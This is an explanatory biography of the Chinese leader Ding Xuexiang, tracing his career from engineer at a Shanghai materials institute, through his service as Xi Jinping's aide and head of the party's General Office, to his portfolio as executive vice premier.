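# Ding Xuexiang's career, from Shanghai materials engineer to executive vice premier of China

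## How did an engineer at a Shanghai institute become a city official?

Ding Xuexiang (born September 1962) is a Chinese politician who ranks sixth among the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making body. Since March 2023 he has also been the first-ranked of China's four vice premiers, and his duties include science and technology. He trained as a mechanical engineer and spent 17 years at a state materials institute in Shanghai. He then held a series of posts in the city's party and government, and from 2013 to 2023 he worked in Beijing on the staff of Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary and China's president.

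### Party and state

China has parallel party and government hierarchies that run from Beijing down to the city district. In a city such as Shanghai, a party secretary leads the party committee and outranks the mayor, who leads the government. The party committee sets overall policy and chooses people for senior jobs in both hierarchies, while the government runs the agencies, spends the budget and delivers services. Officials commonly hold a title in each, and the party title is often the better guide to their standing. The mayor, for example, is usually also a deputy secretary of the party committee.

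Nationally, a party congress meets every five years and elects the Central Committee, which in 2022 had 205 full members and 171 alternates, who attend but cannot vote. The Central Committee elects the Politburo, which has had 24 members since 2022, and the Politburo's seven-member Standing Committee. In practice, the top leaders agree on the names before these votes. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, an online guide to the leadership, describes supreme power as resting with Xi himself, who won a third five-year term as general secretary in October 2022 and filled the top posts with allies.

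The State Council, China's central government, consists of the premier, the vice premiers, the ministers and a few others. The National People's Congress, the country's legislature, formally appoints them from names the party leadership has already chosen. Ding belongs to both the State Council and the party's Politburo Standing Committee, whose decisions the State Council carries out. His government post is customarily called "executive vice premier", but the formal title is vice premier.

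### Education

The most detailed official account of Ding's early life is Xinhua's *Ding Xuexiang* (2017), a list of posts and dates that the state news agency issued when he joined the Politburo. It gives his origin as Nantong, a city in Jiangsu province near the mouth of the Yangtze, and his birth date as September 1962. Xinhua's *Brief introductions of members of CPC central leading bodies* (2022) gives the same month and year. Some online biographies give 13 September 1961, but King (2022), in *Xi Jinping's Politburo*, a profile for the American media-monitoring institute MEMRI, gives 13 September 1962. Cai's *Ding Xuexiang, ‘Xi’s most trusted aide’, joins party’s top decision-making body* reported his age as 60 in October 2022, which also fits the later year. The official date is therefore better supported. By that date, he was only 15 or 16 when he entered college in 1978, soon after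 China had brought back competitive entrance examinations, and 19 when he started work in August 1982.

He studied forging and pressing technology and equipment. Forging shapes a piece of metal by force, usually while it is hot, rather than by melting it and pouring it into a mould. A forging hammer does this with repeated blows, while a press squeezes the metal slowly, often between shaped blocks called dies. This closes small cavities and lines up the metal's grain with the shape of the part, so manufacturers forge parts that must survive heavy loads, such as crankshafts and turbine rotors. Students of the subject learn how metal flows under pressure and how to design forging machines.

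Ding studied at the Northeast Heavy Machinery Institute in Qiqihar, in the far northeastern province of Heilongjiang, from 1978 to 1982. Li gives this location in *Ding Xuexiang*, a profile for the Brookings Institution in Washington, and adds that the college is now Yanshan University. China Vitae's *Ding Xuexiang* (2017), an entry in an online database of Chinese officials, instead lists him at Yanshan University in Qinhuangdao, on the coast of Hebei province. That entry uses the college's modern name and address, but the college moved south only after Ding's student years.

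While working at the institute, Ding studied part-time for a second degree, in administrative management, at Fudan University in Shanghai. The degree is called a Master of Science, though the School of Management taught it. Xinhua dates the programme to 1989–94, while Li dates it to 1994–96 and lists the school as unknown. Li's dates may come from the layout of the official biography, which lists the degree directly under the post Ding held from 1994 to 1996. The biography names the school and gives the degree its own dates, and King also names Fudan.

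### The institute years, 1982–99

The table sets out Ding's posts up to 2006 as Xinhua lists them, with the administrative titles apart from the political ones.

| Years | Administrative post | Party or Youth League post |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–84 | Researcher, Section Nine | None listed |
| 1984–88 | Deputy director of the institute's general office | Secretary of its Communist Youth League committee |
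| 1988–92 | Director of the general office | Head of the publicity department |
| 1992–94 | Head of Section Nine | None listed |
| 1994–96 | Deputy director of the institute | None listed |
| 1996–99 | Director of the institute | Deputy party secretary |
| 1999–2001 | Deputy director, Shanghai Science and Technology Commission | None listed |
| 2001–04 | Acting head, then head, of Zhabei District | Deputy secretary, district party committee |
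| 2004–06 | Director of the city's Personnel Bureau and Staffing Office | Deputy head, city party Organization Department |

The Shanghai Research Institute of Materials studied how the metals, plastics and composites in machines behave and why they fail, so that China's machine builders could choose the right material for a part. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization's *Design of a materials fatigue testing laboratory* records the findings of Antony Morrison, a foreign testing expert who spent three months working mainly at the institute from March 1981, the year before Ding arrived. The institute came under the First Ministry of Machine Building (King uses its later name, the Ministry of Machinery Industry), through a Beijing body that controlled eight research institutes. Ten of its twelve departments did technical research, on subjects such as strength, wear, powder metallurgy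 and the detection of hidden flaws. The other two were a technical information department and a workshop.

Morrison specialised in fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads. He saw plenty of fundamental research on it in the institutes and factories he visited, but little data that designers could use, and he blamed a shortage of modern test machines, instruments and computers. He planned a new laboratory at the institute to test materials for turbines, pressure vessels, cars and offshore drilling equipment, with 11 to 14 engineers and about 20 junior ones. Ding joined a workplace of this kind in August 1982, one that did practical work tied to heavy industry and was short of equipment. According to King, Ding was assigned there, which was how graduates in China usually got their first jobs at the time.

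It is uncertain what Ding worked on at the institute. Xinhua places him in Section Nine but does not name its subject. In 1981 the institute's Department 9 studied the corrosion of metals, while Department 6 handled forging, the subject of Ding's degree. If the department numbers were the same when he joined, he went to work on rust, pitting and stress corrosion. But the numbers may well have changed, or "section" may refer to a different unit, though Li translates the name as No. 9 Department.

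After two years as a researcher, he became deputy director of the institute's general office, which handles paperwork and meetings, and secretary of the institute's Communist Youth League committee in 1984. The League is the party's organisation for young people, and running a branch has long been a way into a political career. Ding joined the party that October, at 22. Four years later he took charge of both the general office and the publicity department, which handles the party's political messages to staff. Li translates the department's name as "Propaganda Department".

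Ding spent two of his 17 years at the institute as a researcher, eight in office and political work, two as head of Section Nine, and the last five in the institute's top management. The Diplomat's *Xi Loyalist Ding Xuexiang Could Benefit From Factional Infighting* (2022) describes the period as a research career that moved through administrative and party positions, but the dates support the administrative and party part of that description better than the research part. Before he was about 22, he had already begun running an office for other people, the kind of work that would later take him to Beijing.

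Ding's return to Section Nine in 1992 does break the pattern. It put him in charge of a technical unit for the first time, and anyone who hoped to direct a research institute may have needed such experience. While in that post, he also attended a course for young and middle-aged officials at the Shanghai party committee's school from September to December 1993. The party uses such courses to train people it may promote. He became deputy director of the institute in 1994 and director in 1996, at 33 or 34.

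While director, he was also the institute's deputy party secretary. Some accounts call him party secretary, which would have put him in charge of both the administration and the party organization, but Xinhua and Li both give the lower title. Chinese cities have a similar arrangement, in which the head of the administration is also a deputy secretary of the party committee.

In 2022 Xinhua still described Ding as a "professor-level senior engineer", the highest grade for engineers in China and roughly equal to a full professor. Neither Xinhua nor Li nor King names a paper, patent or project of his, though short political biographies seldom mention such things. The title alone is weak evidence of technical work, since he had spent most of his time in management.

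The same biographers also record nothing about how the institute fared under him, but the general conditions for Chinese research institutes at the time are clearer. In June 1995, when Ding was deputy director, a team of American government and university scientists toured 30 Chinese institutions, though not his. Hsu and Schwartz (1995), in *A Glimpse of Materials Research in China*, reported that the authorities had told institutes and universities in the mid-1980s to finance a growing share of their work through business ventures. Some claimed that these ventures now supplied 50 to 80 percent of their research budgets. The visitors worried that product development would crowd out basic research. A director who took over in 1996, as Ding did, would have had to find customers as well as run laboratories, and Ding's management degree would have been of some use. The Diplomat describes the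 institute as now a state-owned enterprise under the China Machinery Industry Federation but gives no date for the change, so it is unknown whether Ding had any part in it.

### City posts, 1999–2006

In 1999 Ding left his industrial research institute to become a deputy director of the Shanghai Municipal Science and Technology Commission, the city government's science agency. The commission draws up research plans, funds projects and supports technology companies. The move took him from institute manager to city official, though he still worked in a field close to his old one.

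Xinhua adds "director general level" in brackets after the title. Chinese officials have a rank as well as a job, and the note means Ding held the rank of a full bureau chief while serving as a deputy. For the same two years, China Vitae instead lists the municipal party committee's Science and Technology Work Committee. This is the commission's party counterpart, and officials often serve in both, so both entries could be correct. Li and King agree with Xinhua on the government post.

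In 2001 Ding became deputy party secretary and acting head of the district government in Zhabei, then a crowded, largely working-class area around Shanghai's main railway station. The district covered 29 square kilometres and had about 847,000 residents in 2013, two years before the city merged it into neighbouring Jing'an. An official usually holds the "acting" title after the party has chosen him and before the local people's congress formally votes. Ding later became head of the district. A district head is responsible for the budget, schools, housing, local business and redevelopment, and works under the district's party secretary.

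The Diplomat calls Ding's three years in Zhabei a requisite stint at prefectural level, the administrative tier below a province. Shanghai ranks as a province, so its districts are at that level. The party generally wants its future leaders to have run a place before it gives them anything larger. Cai points out that Ding reached the Standing Committee in 2022 without ever having been a provincial party chief or governor, so Zhabei was his only experience of running a territory. It is also one of the least documented periods of his career. His biographers give his titles and dates there but connect him with no particular project, dispute or decision, so there is little basis for judging how well he ran the district.

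Ding's next appointment, in 2004, was as a deputy head of the Organization Department of the Shanghai party committee. An organization department is the party's personnel office for senior posts. It keeps files on officials, assesses them, and recommends whom to promote, move or remove. The party committee makes the final decision, using the department's candidates and assessments.

Ding held the matching government job at the same time, as director of the Shanghai Personnel Bureau, which managed the city's civil servants and professional staff. He was also secretary of the bureau's leading party members group, the small party body that makes the main decisions inside a government agency. As director of the city's Staffing Office, he oversaw how many official positions each public body could have. Xinhua also lists him as a vice president of the Shanghai Academy of Governance and of the municipal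 party school, where he had taken a course eleven years earlier.

How Ding rose so far is partly guesswork. The Diplomat suggests that he was competent and that a party leader, whom it does not name, picked him out early and protected him. His high rank in 1999 and his quick moves through science, district and personnel posts are consistent with that, but a personnel department might have arranged the same for any promising manager without a patron. Xi did not come to Shanghai until 2007, so he is very unlikely to have been Ding's protector in these years. By then Ding was already in the city party's headquarters, where he had become a deputy secretary-general and director of the municipal committee's general office in 2006.

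## How did he become Xi Jinping's aide, and what did the job involve?

When Xi Jinping arrived in Shanghai in March 2007, Ding was already running the office that would serve him. He directed the municipal party committee's general office and, as a deputy secretary-general, helped manage the committee's staff. Xinhua lists a third post from 2006, secretary of the party committee that looked after party life among employees of the municipal committee's organs. King adds that Ding handled those organs' confidential affairs.

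| Years | Ding's main post | Leader he served |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–07 | Deputy secretary-general and general office director, Shanghai party committee | Chen Liangyu, Han Zheng (acting), then Xi Jinping |
| 2007–12 | Secretary-general, Shanghai party committee | Xi until late October 2007, then Yu Zhengsheng |
| 2012–13 | Secretary, Shanghai Political and Legal Affairs Committee | Yu, then Han |
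| 2013–15 | Deputy director, General Office; director, Office of the General Secretary | Xi |
| 2015–17 | Deputy director in charge of routine work, General Office; director, Office of the General Secretary | Xi |
| 2017–23 | Director, General Office; director, Office of the General Secretary | Xi |

### Seven months with Xi

Shanghai had four party leaders in about 13 months around this time. In September 2006 the central leadership dismissed Chen Liangyu, the city's party secretary, over the misuse of its social security fund. Mayor Han Zheng filled in until Xi came from neighbouring Zhejiang province, and Yu Zhengsheng replaced Xi the following autumn. Li's Brookings profile and Cai both list Chen among the secretaries Ding served. Xinhua gives no month for Ding's 2006 appointment, so he served under Chen for nine months at most and perhaps only weeks.

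Xi took office in Shanghai on 24 March 2007 and stayed for seven months and four days, according to *上海是党的诞生地，要牢记历史使命* ("Shanghai is the party's birthplace; remember the historic mission"), part of a Chinese series on his time in the city. A profile that FX Empire carried in 2022 rounds this up to eight months. Ding worked at the headquarters throughout. He became secretary-general in 2007, which gave him a seat on the municipal standing committee, the group of senior officials who run the city. Xinhua does not give the month, but a new standing committee followed the municipal party congress that opened on 24 May, so he was most likely promoted in late May.

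King describes Ding in these months as Xi's "personal political secretary", which blurs two jobs. A secretary-general runs the staff of the whole committee, whoever leads it. Zhong Shaojun was Xi's personal secretary, and had come with him from Zhejiang and later followed him to Beijing.

Still, the two men must have seen a lot of each other. Zhou Weizhong, who headed a division of Ding's general office, described those months in a 2018 interview, reprinted in *习近平谈办公室工作* (2022) ("Xi Jinping on office work"), a collection of speeches and recollections. Xi's first big task was the May congress, two months after he arrived. The staff had planned four meetings to gather opinions on his report and suggested dropping or merging one or two to save time. Xi refused, and all four went ahead. He also wanted meeting papers sent out earlier and questioned a procedure that required two rounds of approval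 for the same request.

The Shanghai series adds that Xi held one-to-one talks with every general office official from deputy director upwards, a group that would have included Ding. It also reports that the office's supervision section, which follows up on decisions, received 37 written instructions from Xi between late June and 2 August 2007. The section had completed 22 by 2 August and finished the rest within a month.

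Zhou's interview does not mention Ding, although by 2018 Ding was one of the most senior officials in the country. King writes that Ding "deeply impressed" Xi with his administrative skills but cites no source. The claim is plausible, given how closely the two worked together and Ding's later rise, but no first-hand account from Xi or Ding supports it.

### Yu's chief of staff, and an article on serving leaders

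Ding then worked for Yu for about five years, far longer than he had worked for Xi in Shanghai. In June 2008, eight months into that period, he published an article in *Secretary Work*, a magazine run by the General Office of the Central Committee in Beijing. According to King's summary, Ding wrote that secretaries should think what a leader thinks, respond urgently to the leader's needs, and be "loyal and reliable".

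Ding was serving Yu at the time, and his wording was conventional, so it need not be read as a message to Xi. In early 2005 Xi had told the general office in Zhejiang to think what the provincial committee was thinking and to feel the urgency of whatever it found urgent. Ding may have borrowed the formula from him, or both may have taken it from common party usage. But Xi spoke of serving a committee, which he said was the same as serving the public, while Ding, at least in King's English summary, wrote of serving a leader.

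In 2012 Ding moved from staff work to law enforcement as secretary of Shanghai's Political and Legal Affairs Committee, the party body that supervises the police, prosecutors, courts, prisons and state security agencies. It sets their priorities, settles disputes between them and has a say in their senior appointments. Xi had changed the committee's position slightly in 2007, when he decided that the party groups inside the city's high court and prosecutors' office should also report to the standing committee every year. Zhou recalled that the staff had thought the Political and Legal Affairs Committee's own report would be enough.

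Ding held the post for less than a year and a half. Xinhua dates it to 2012–13, while Li's profile lists only 2013. In November 2012, the party congress that made Xi general secretary also elected Ding an alternate member of the Central Committee. By mid-May 2013, he was in Beijing.

### The move to Beijing

The public learned of Ding's new job in July 2013, when the *Hubei Daily*, a provincial newspaper, identified him as director of the General Secretary's Office in its coverage of a three-day visit by Xi. The South China Morning Post's *Xi names low-key outsider as personal secretary* reported that this was his first public appearance since he had become a deputy director of the General Office in mid-May. An unnamed source close to Ding praised his memory and writing, and said he could quickly turn a boss's remarks on a trip into an official notice without looking at notes. Because the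 source was close to Ding, the praise is weak evidence of his talent, but it does show which skills the job required.

The newspaper also noted that Ding came from an ordinary family and had no special political connections in Beijing. It suggested that this could help him. Without allies of his own in the capital, he would depend on Xi. Another of its articles, *Inside Xi Jinping's inner circle*, describes how Xi filled his circle with aides and colleagues from his earlier postings, while his predecessors Hu Jintao and Jiang Zemin relied more on established factions.

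Ding's route had a precedent. *Xi Jinping's Inner Circle*, a series of articles by Cheng Li, who also compiled the Brookings profile, traces the careers of leaders' secretaries. When Jiang left Shanghai to become general secretary in 1989, he took his secretary-general there, Zeng Qinghong, with him. Zeng became deputy director of the General Office and, four years later, its director. Ding's rise from deputy director to director also took four years. Unlike Zeng, though, Ding did not move with his leader, and was transferred more than five years after Xi left Shanghai. Xi could hardly have given Ding this job sooner, since Xi became general secretary only in November 2012.

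### What the two offices do

The General Office serves the whole central leadership, under the direction of the Politburo Standing Committee. The fullest scholarly description used here is *Lifting the veil on the CCP's personal secretary (mishu) system*, a chapter of the ANU Press book *Reshaping the State* that draws on memoirs and interviews. *Mishu* is Chinese for "secretary" and covers everyone from typists to chiefs of staff. The office's Secretarial Bureau handles daily business and keeps people on duty around the clock to alert leaders to emergencies. The Confidential Bureau protects documents, and the Confidential Communication Bureau carries them to the provinces. Another bureau handles petitions and complaints. The Security Bureau guards everyone of Politburo rank and above, and arranges their protection whenever they leave Zhongnanhai, the walled leadership compound in Beijing.

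Xi set out how he wanted the office to work in a speech to its staff in May 2014, a year after Ding joined. He told them to collect information from around the country, analyse it and report it at once. They were also to offer ideas before a decision and follow up each of the leadership's instructions until it was carried out. He put loyalty first among his demands. He quoted an old saying that even a prime minister's doorkeeper ranks as a minor official, and warned the staff not to use the office's name for their own advantage.

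Central procedures for meetings are secret, but the equivalent work in Zhejiang under Xi is better documented. Hu Qingguo, who headed the division that served the provincial standing committee, described the sequence in a 2017 interview in *习近平谈办公室工作*. His staff collected proposed agenda items, consulted the departments concerned, checked the papers, ran the meeting room, took notes and drafted the minutes. They sorted the items into those required by the rules, those required by custom, those in the year's work plan, and those raised by a member or chosen by the party secretary, then drew up a schedule. The central office probably follows a similar order.

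An official who does this work has influence even without a vote, because leaders can discuss only what reaches them. *Lifting the veil* describes the influence secretaries gain from shaping agendas and gathering information as "nondecision power", a term from the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz.

The Office of the General Secretary is much more personal. Each member of the Standing Committee has an executive office with secretaries for political work, confidential papers, security and daily life. Leaders usually choose their own secretaries, and their wishes come first, although the General Office formally assigns the secretaries and its bureaus give them professional guidance. The political secretary often heads the office, drafts documents, speaks for the leader to other departments, and is the first contact for anyone who wants to reach the leader.

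How much a political secretary can do depends on the boss. Zhu Rongji, premier from 1998 to 2003, preferred to do the work himself, while his predecessor, Li Peng, delegated a great deal. Xi's office also had specialists, so Ding did not control every subject personally. Li (2015) identifies Zhong Shaojun as the office's deputy director, responsible for military affairs, and Zhu Guofeng as its secretary for foreign affairs.

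### Running both offices

Ding belonged to both offices from 2013. According to Xinhua, he became the General Office's deputy director in charge of routine work in 2015, with the rank of a minister. Li Zhanshu, an old friend of Xi's, remained director. The Brookings profile dates Ding's appointment to 2016, but Xinhua's official biography is the better authority on a party post.

In October 2017 Ding joined the 25-member Politburo and the Secretariat, which carries out day-to-day work for the Politburo and its Standing Committee. Xinhua's biography that week still listed him as a deputy director of the General Office. Caixin's *Former Xi Aide to Head Organizing Unit of Party's Key Decision Making* (2017) reported that he appeared beside Xi as the office's director at a meeting in Beijing on 30 October. There had been no official announcement of his promotion.

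It was unusual for one person to hold both posts. In Hu Jintao's second term, Ling Jihua directed the General Office while Chen Shiju ran Hu's own office. Li Zhanshu and Ding divided the jobs similarly under Xi until 2017. After that, Ding ran both the General Office, which prepared papers for the leadership, and Xi's office, which put them in front of Xi. Neil Thomas, then an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Cai in 2022 that Ding managed Xi's agendas, briefings and meetings and went with him to almost every official engagement. Ding accompanied Xi to places as different as a Beijing steamed-bun shop and Donald Trump's Mar-a-Lago club in Florida.

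Neither King nor Li gives an example of Ding using his position to hold back a paper or keep a visitor away from Xi. *Lifting the veil* cites one observer, Cheng Xiaonong, who attributes Ding's power to his ability to work out what Xi wants even when Xi speaks vaguely. If Cheng is right, Ding's influence lay mostly in interpreting Xi's wishes, which is hard to see from outside.

According to the same chapter, outside observers widely believe that Ding also headed the office of the National Security Commission, the party body that coordinates foreign affairs, intelligence and the military. This is unconfirmed, but the post would have greatly extended his influence.

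Many directors have gone on to join the top leadership. In 2015 Li counted 11 directors since 1949, of whom seven had later sat on the Politburo Standing Committee. Li Zhanshu became the eighth in 2017. Of the 11, only Ling Jihua, who fell in a corruption case, failed to reach the Politburo. Li also found that 16 of the 25 Politburo members at the time had been *mishu*, though he defined the term broadly enough to include Premier Li Keqiang, who was once secretary-general of a national student federation.

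### Power over other leaders

King makes two much stronger claims about the General Office. The first is that Ding, as director, could monitor other leaders for Xi. Part of this follows from the office's ordinary duties. It guards Politburo members and arranges their security outside the compound, so its staff know a good deal about where the members go. Record-keeping provides more information. In Zhejiang, for example, Hu Qingguo's division compiled a monthly log of the standing committee members' official activities. In October 1976 Wang Dongxing, then director of the General Office, went further and used the leadership's guard unit to arrest Mao's widow and her three main allies.

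However, the claim that Ding carried out covert surveillance is an inference. Other leaders' personal staff answered first to their own bosses. Xi also had his own man in charge of the guards. Li records that Wang Shaojun, Xi's chief bodyguard for seven years, became director of the Security Bureau in March 2015. The bureau belonged to the General Office, but Xi could give it instructions without going through Ding.

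King also claims that, because the office provides leaders' medical care, its director could in extreme circumstances let Xi decide whether they live or die. King says this earned Ding the nickname "chief of staff with a knife", but doesn't say who used it. Arranging medical care is one of the office's recognised duties, but King assumes that a director would order doctors to harm or abandon a patient and that they would obey. King cites no case in which Ding interfered with anyone's treatment, so the claim is speculation about what the post might allow.

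### The handover

Ding was still director of the General Office when he joined the Standing Committee in October 2022. Xinhua also listed him at the time as secretary of the Working Committee of Central Party and State Institutions, which oversees party organisations in the central bureaucracy. He had done similar work on a smaller scale in Shanghai in 2006. Cai Qi, who had worked under Xi in Fujian province, had fully taken over as director by March 2023, when Ding became vice premier.

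It is less clear who took over Xi's personal office. *Lifting the veil* argues that Ding probably kept the post after the 2022 congress, since no credible evidence points to anyone else. That argument is weak, because a successor could easily have started without public notice. The party did not announce Ding's own promotion in 2017, and his 2013 appointment to Xi's office came to light through a provincial newspaper.

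## How did he reach the Standing Committee, and what does he do as executive vice premier?

On 23 October 2022, the day after the 20th Party Congress ended, the new Central Committee elected Ding to the Politburo Standing Committee. He ranked sixth of its seven members and, at 60, was the youngest. His rank probably reflected the job the party had in mind for him more than his personal influence. Zhang Gaoli and Han Zheng, the two executive vice premiers before him, both ranked seventh.

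Leaders at this level have usually run a province or one of the four cities that rank as provinces (Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing), but Ding had run only a district of Shanghai. According to MERICS's *Meet China's new Politburo Standing Committee*, a set of profiles from a Berlin institute that studies China, this lack of provincial experience set him apart from other top officials. Wang Huning, the party's chief theorist, had never run a province or city either, but he was about to chair an advisory body, while Ding was about to become the premier's deputy.

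| Executive vice premier | Term | Main posts beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Li Keqiang | 2008–13 | Governor, then party secretary, of Henan; party secretary of Liaoning |
| Zhang Gaoli | 2013–18 | Governor, then party secretary, of Shandong; party secretary of Tianjin |
| Han Zheng | 2018–23 | Mayor, then party secretary, of Shanghai |
| Ding Xuexiang | 2023– | Director of the General Office |

Before Ding, the last executive vice premier who had never led a province was Li Lanqing, who held the post from 1998 to 2003. But Li had been foreign trade minister and had already served five years as a vice premier, while Ding had never headed a ministry.

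Xi's method of choosing the leadership helped Ding, whom he already knew well. According to Asia Society, Xi replaced the straw poll of senior officials with interviews before the 2017 congress. He reportedly spoke with 30 leaders in 2022, down from 57 in 2017, and the criteria that year put political standards first.

### Loyalty and coordination

In *The 20th Party Congress*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Lam (2022) attributed the whole line-up to loyalty to Xi. He described the new leaders as Xi supporters who mostly knew ideology, propaganda and party-building, and said almost none had experience in finance or economics. Observers had generally expected the executive vice premiership to go to Hu Chunhua, a sitting vice premier who had run Guangdong, one of China's richest provinces, but Hu lost even his Politburo seat.

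Others gave Ding more credit for ability. MERICS called him a staunch loyalist but thought his grasp of the party's inner workings, his pragmatism and his hard work had also won Xi's trust. Cai reported that people considered him quite capable. In November 2022 Voice of America's Chinese service described him as loyal and strong in coordination, but short of experience in managing the economy and in matters that affect daily life.

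Hu's fall is the best evidence for the loyalty explanation, since he was much better qualified than Ding on paper. But loyalty does not explain why Xi gave this job to Ding. Cai Qi had run Beijing and Li Xi had run Guangdong, and both were close to Xi, yet they received party posts. An executive vice premier spends much of his time getting ministries to agree and following up on decisions, which is close to what Ding had done in the General Office. Xi may well have wanted a coordinator he trusted, though there is little evidence of Ding's skill in that role.

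The criticism about the economy applied to most of the new team. Asia Society said that Ding, Premier Li Qiang and Vice Premier He Lifeng had less experience of national or provincial leadership than their predecessors. Brookings' *China's new State Council* predicted that all ten members of the State Council's executive committee would be new to that body, the largest turnover in its history. Zhou and Chen (2023), of the National University of Singapore, took a kinder view, calling the new team a technocratic cabinet made up largely of people with expertise in science and technology. Ding's education fits that description better than his career does.

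### Taking office

The National People's Congress made Ding a vice premier on 12 March 2023. Caixin's *China Concludes Central Government Reshuffle With New Vice Premiers, State Councilors* (2023) reported that Li Qiang, who had become premier the day before, nominated him and the other three vice premiers.

Li's nomination came near the end of a longer party procedure. Candidates need approval from the Politburo Standing Committee, then the Politburo, and then the Central Committee, which meets shortly before the legislature. By March 2023 Ding sat on both the Standing Committee and the Politburo. After the legislature votes, the president signs the appointment order and the vice premiers swear an oath to the constitution. They may serve two consecutive five-year terms, so Ding could hold the post until March 2033.

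By law the premier is in charge of the whole State Council, and each vice premier oversees a group of ministries and agencies. Vice premiers also lead some projects that need ministers from a colleague's group, according to the Fairbank Center's infographic on China's economic governance. The economist Barry Naughton, writing for the Hoover Institution in 2018, called these portfolios "fuzzy". A new vice premier takes over roughly the same portfolio as a predecessor, but outsiders can't easily see its exact boundaries.

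One of the roles Ding inherited is co-chairing the main council for cooperation between China and Singapore, as Zhang and Han each did before him. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier to visit Singapore* (2026) announced that he would co-chair the council's 22nd meeting during a trip on 22–23 November, along with meetings on joint projects in Suzhou, Tianjin and Chongqing.

The first-ranked vice premier also stands in for the premier. The South China Morning Post's *Few surprises in delegation of duties for new vice-premiers* reported in 2008 that Li Keqiang would take over Premier Wen Jiabao's duties whenever Wen was abroad.

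### Ding's share of the work

In April 2023 Neil Thomas, by then at the Asia Society, published a list of the new leaders' assignments. Ding's row in the table below follows that list but adds statistics.

| Vice premier | Post before March 2023 | Main areas |
|---|---|---|
| Ding Xuexiang | Director of the General Office | Development and reform, public finance, tax, environment, education, science and technology, intellectual property, statistics |
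| He Lifeng | Head of the state planning agency | Financial system, commerce, natural resources, housing, transport |
| Zhang Guoqing | Party secretary of Liaoning | Industry and information technology, state-owned enterprises, emergency management |
| Liu Guozhong | Party secretary of Shaanxi until late 2022 | Agriculture and rural affairs, health, poverty relief, meteorology |

"Development and reform" means the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that drafts the five-year plans and approves large investment projects. He Lifeng used to run it. "Public finance" covers government taxes, spending and debt, while He looks after banks and financial markets. Some lists also give public finance to He, but Ding's work in 2026 supports placing it under Ding.

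Ding's science and technology duties overlap with his leadership of the party's Central Science and Technology Commission. He is also responsible for education. In October 2026 he addressed an international vocational education conference in Tianjin and called for closer ties between training and new technologies. China's vocational schools produce more than 10 million graduates a year, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier attends world vocational, technical education development conference* (2026).

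The division of work appears to have held since 2023. In August 2026, for example, Liu Guozhong answered legislators' questions about the countryside, according to the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper. On 7 December 2026, however, state media announced that Zhang Guoqing would become party secretary of Shanghai. He will hold both posts, according to CNA's *China's Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing will serve as Shanghai party chief* (2026). Running a city of about 25 million people may leave him less time for his national duties, some of which could pass to the other vice premiers.

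Ding has a wide portfolio but does not have the final say over it. New State Council rules in 2023 stressed that the government carries out the party's decisions. Alfred Wu, a scholar of public policy in Singapore, told the South China Morning Post that party and cabinet were no longer parallel structures and now formed a "clear pyramid". According to Asia Society, the party's Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, which meets about twice a year, has traditionally made the main decisions on economic policy and public finance.

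A vice premier's influence also depends on his field and on the strength of the premier, as the political scientist Tony Saich explained in Harvard Kennedy School's *Rise of Liu He*. The current premier, Li Qiang, seems to have grown stronger. ChinaFile's *Li Qiang's Quiet Rise* (2025) argued that Xi was delegating key parts of economic policy to him. Ding therefore answers to both Xi and Li on the economy. However, he is the only one of the four vice premiers on the Standing Committee, so he has a say in the party decisions that the others only carry out.

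Much of his visible work consists of inspection tours. In November 2026 he spent three days in Jiangxi province, where he visited a site connected with the Red Army's Long March, a primary school, a university laboratory and several companies. He called for better basic education, more rural jobs and more original research. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses high-quality development in east China's Jiangxi* (2026) mentions no new policy or money. On such tours, Ding tells local officials what the leadership wants from them and can hear their requests.

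### Public finance: Hefei, August 2026

On 25 and 26 August 2026 Ding attended a symposium in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, on pilot programmes for "scientific fiscal management". These programmes aim to make officials spend public money more carefully. They include zero-based budgeting, which requires a department to justify all of its spending each year instead of starting from last year's figure.

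According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Ding told local governments to reduce their hidden debts, which they keep off the official books, often by borrowing through companies they control. He called for punishment of officials who take on new hidden debt. He also wanted the central government to carry a larger share of public spending, local governments to have more revenue of their own, and the tax system to adapt to new kinds of business.

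Ding decided little of this himself. The pilots had begun in 2025, and the proposals on central spending, local revenue and tax closely follow a reform plan that the Central Committee adopted in July 2024. He had a part in that plan as one of seven Standing Committee members, but his individual contribution is unknown. The next steps came from the finance ministry. According to Xinhua, the ministry held its own meeting in Hefei on 26 August, where it set out five priorities and Finance Minister Lan Fo'an said it would extend the pilots.

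Ding reminded provincial party and government leaders that they were personally responsible for managing their finances. As a member of the Standing Committee, he outranks every provincial leader, so he could add authority that a finance minister lacks. A finance minister has the same rank as provincial governors and cannot give them orders.

### Climate diplomacy, 2023–25

Much of Ding's foreign work concerns environmental policy. In July 2023 he led the Chinese side in the fourth EU-China high-level dialogue on environment and climate, opposite Frans Timmermans, then the EU's climate chief. Han Zheng had led the Chinese side before him. The two sides agreed to work for a successful UN climate conference that year and for a global treaty on plastic pollution by 2024, a deadline the negotiating countries later missed. Ding led the Chinese side again in 2024 and 2025.

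He then represented Xi at the annual UN climate conferences in Dubai (COP28, 2023), Baku (COP29, 2024) and Belém, Brazil (COP30, 2025). In Baku he announced that China had provided or mobilised more than 177 billion yuan (about $24 billion) for climate projects in other developing countries since 2016. The figure was useful because rich countries were pressing China to contribute, but China had already committed the money, much of it before he took office.

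China's most important climate decision of the period was its 2035 target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak. Xi announced it himself in September 2025, and Ding presented it in Belém six weeks later. Leaders at these conferences speak and hold meetings in the opening days, and then professional negotiators bargain over the text. Ding oversees the environment ministry, which prepares China's position, so he probably has some influence on that position, though it is unclear from his speeches how much.

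### Hong Kong and Macau

In March 2023 Ding also succeeded Han as head of the party's leading group on Hong Kong and Macau, which have their own legal systems and governments. According to The Standard's *Ding to oversee HK and Macau affairs*, he already knew the subject, having gone to Hong Kong with Xi twice and sat in on many of Xi's meetings with the territories' chief executives. A separate party office does the daily work.

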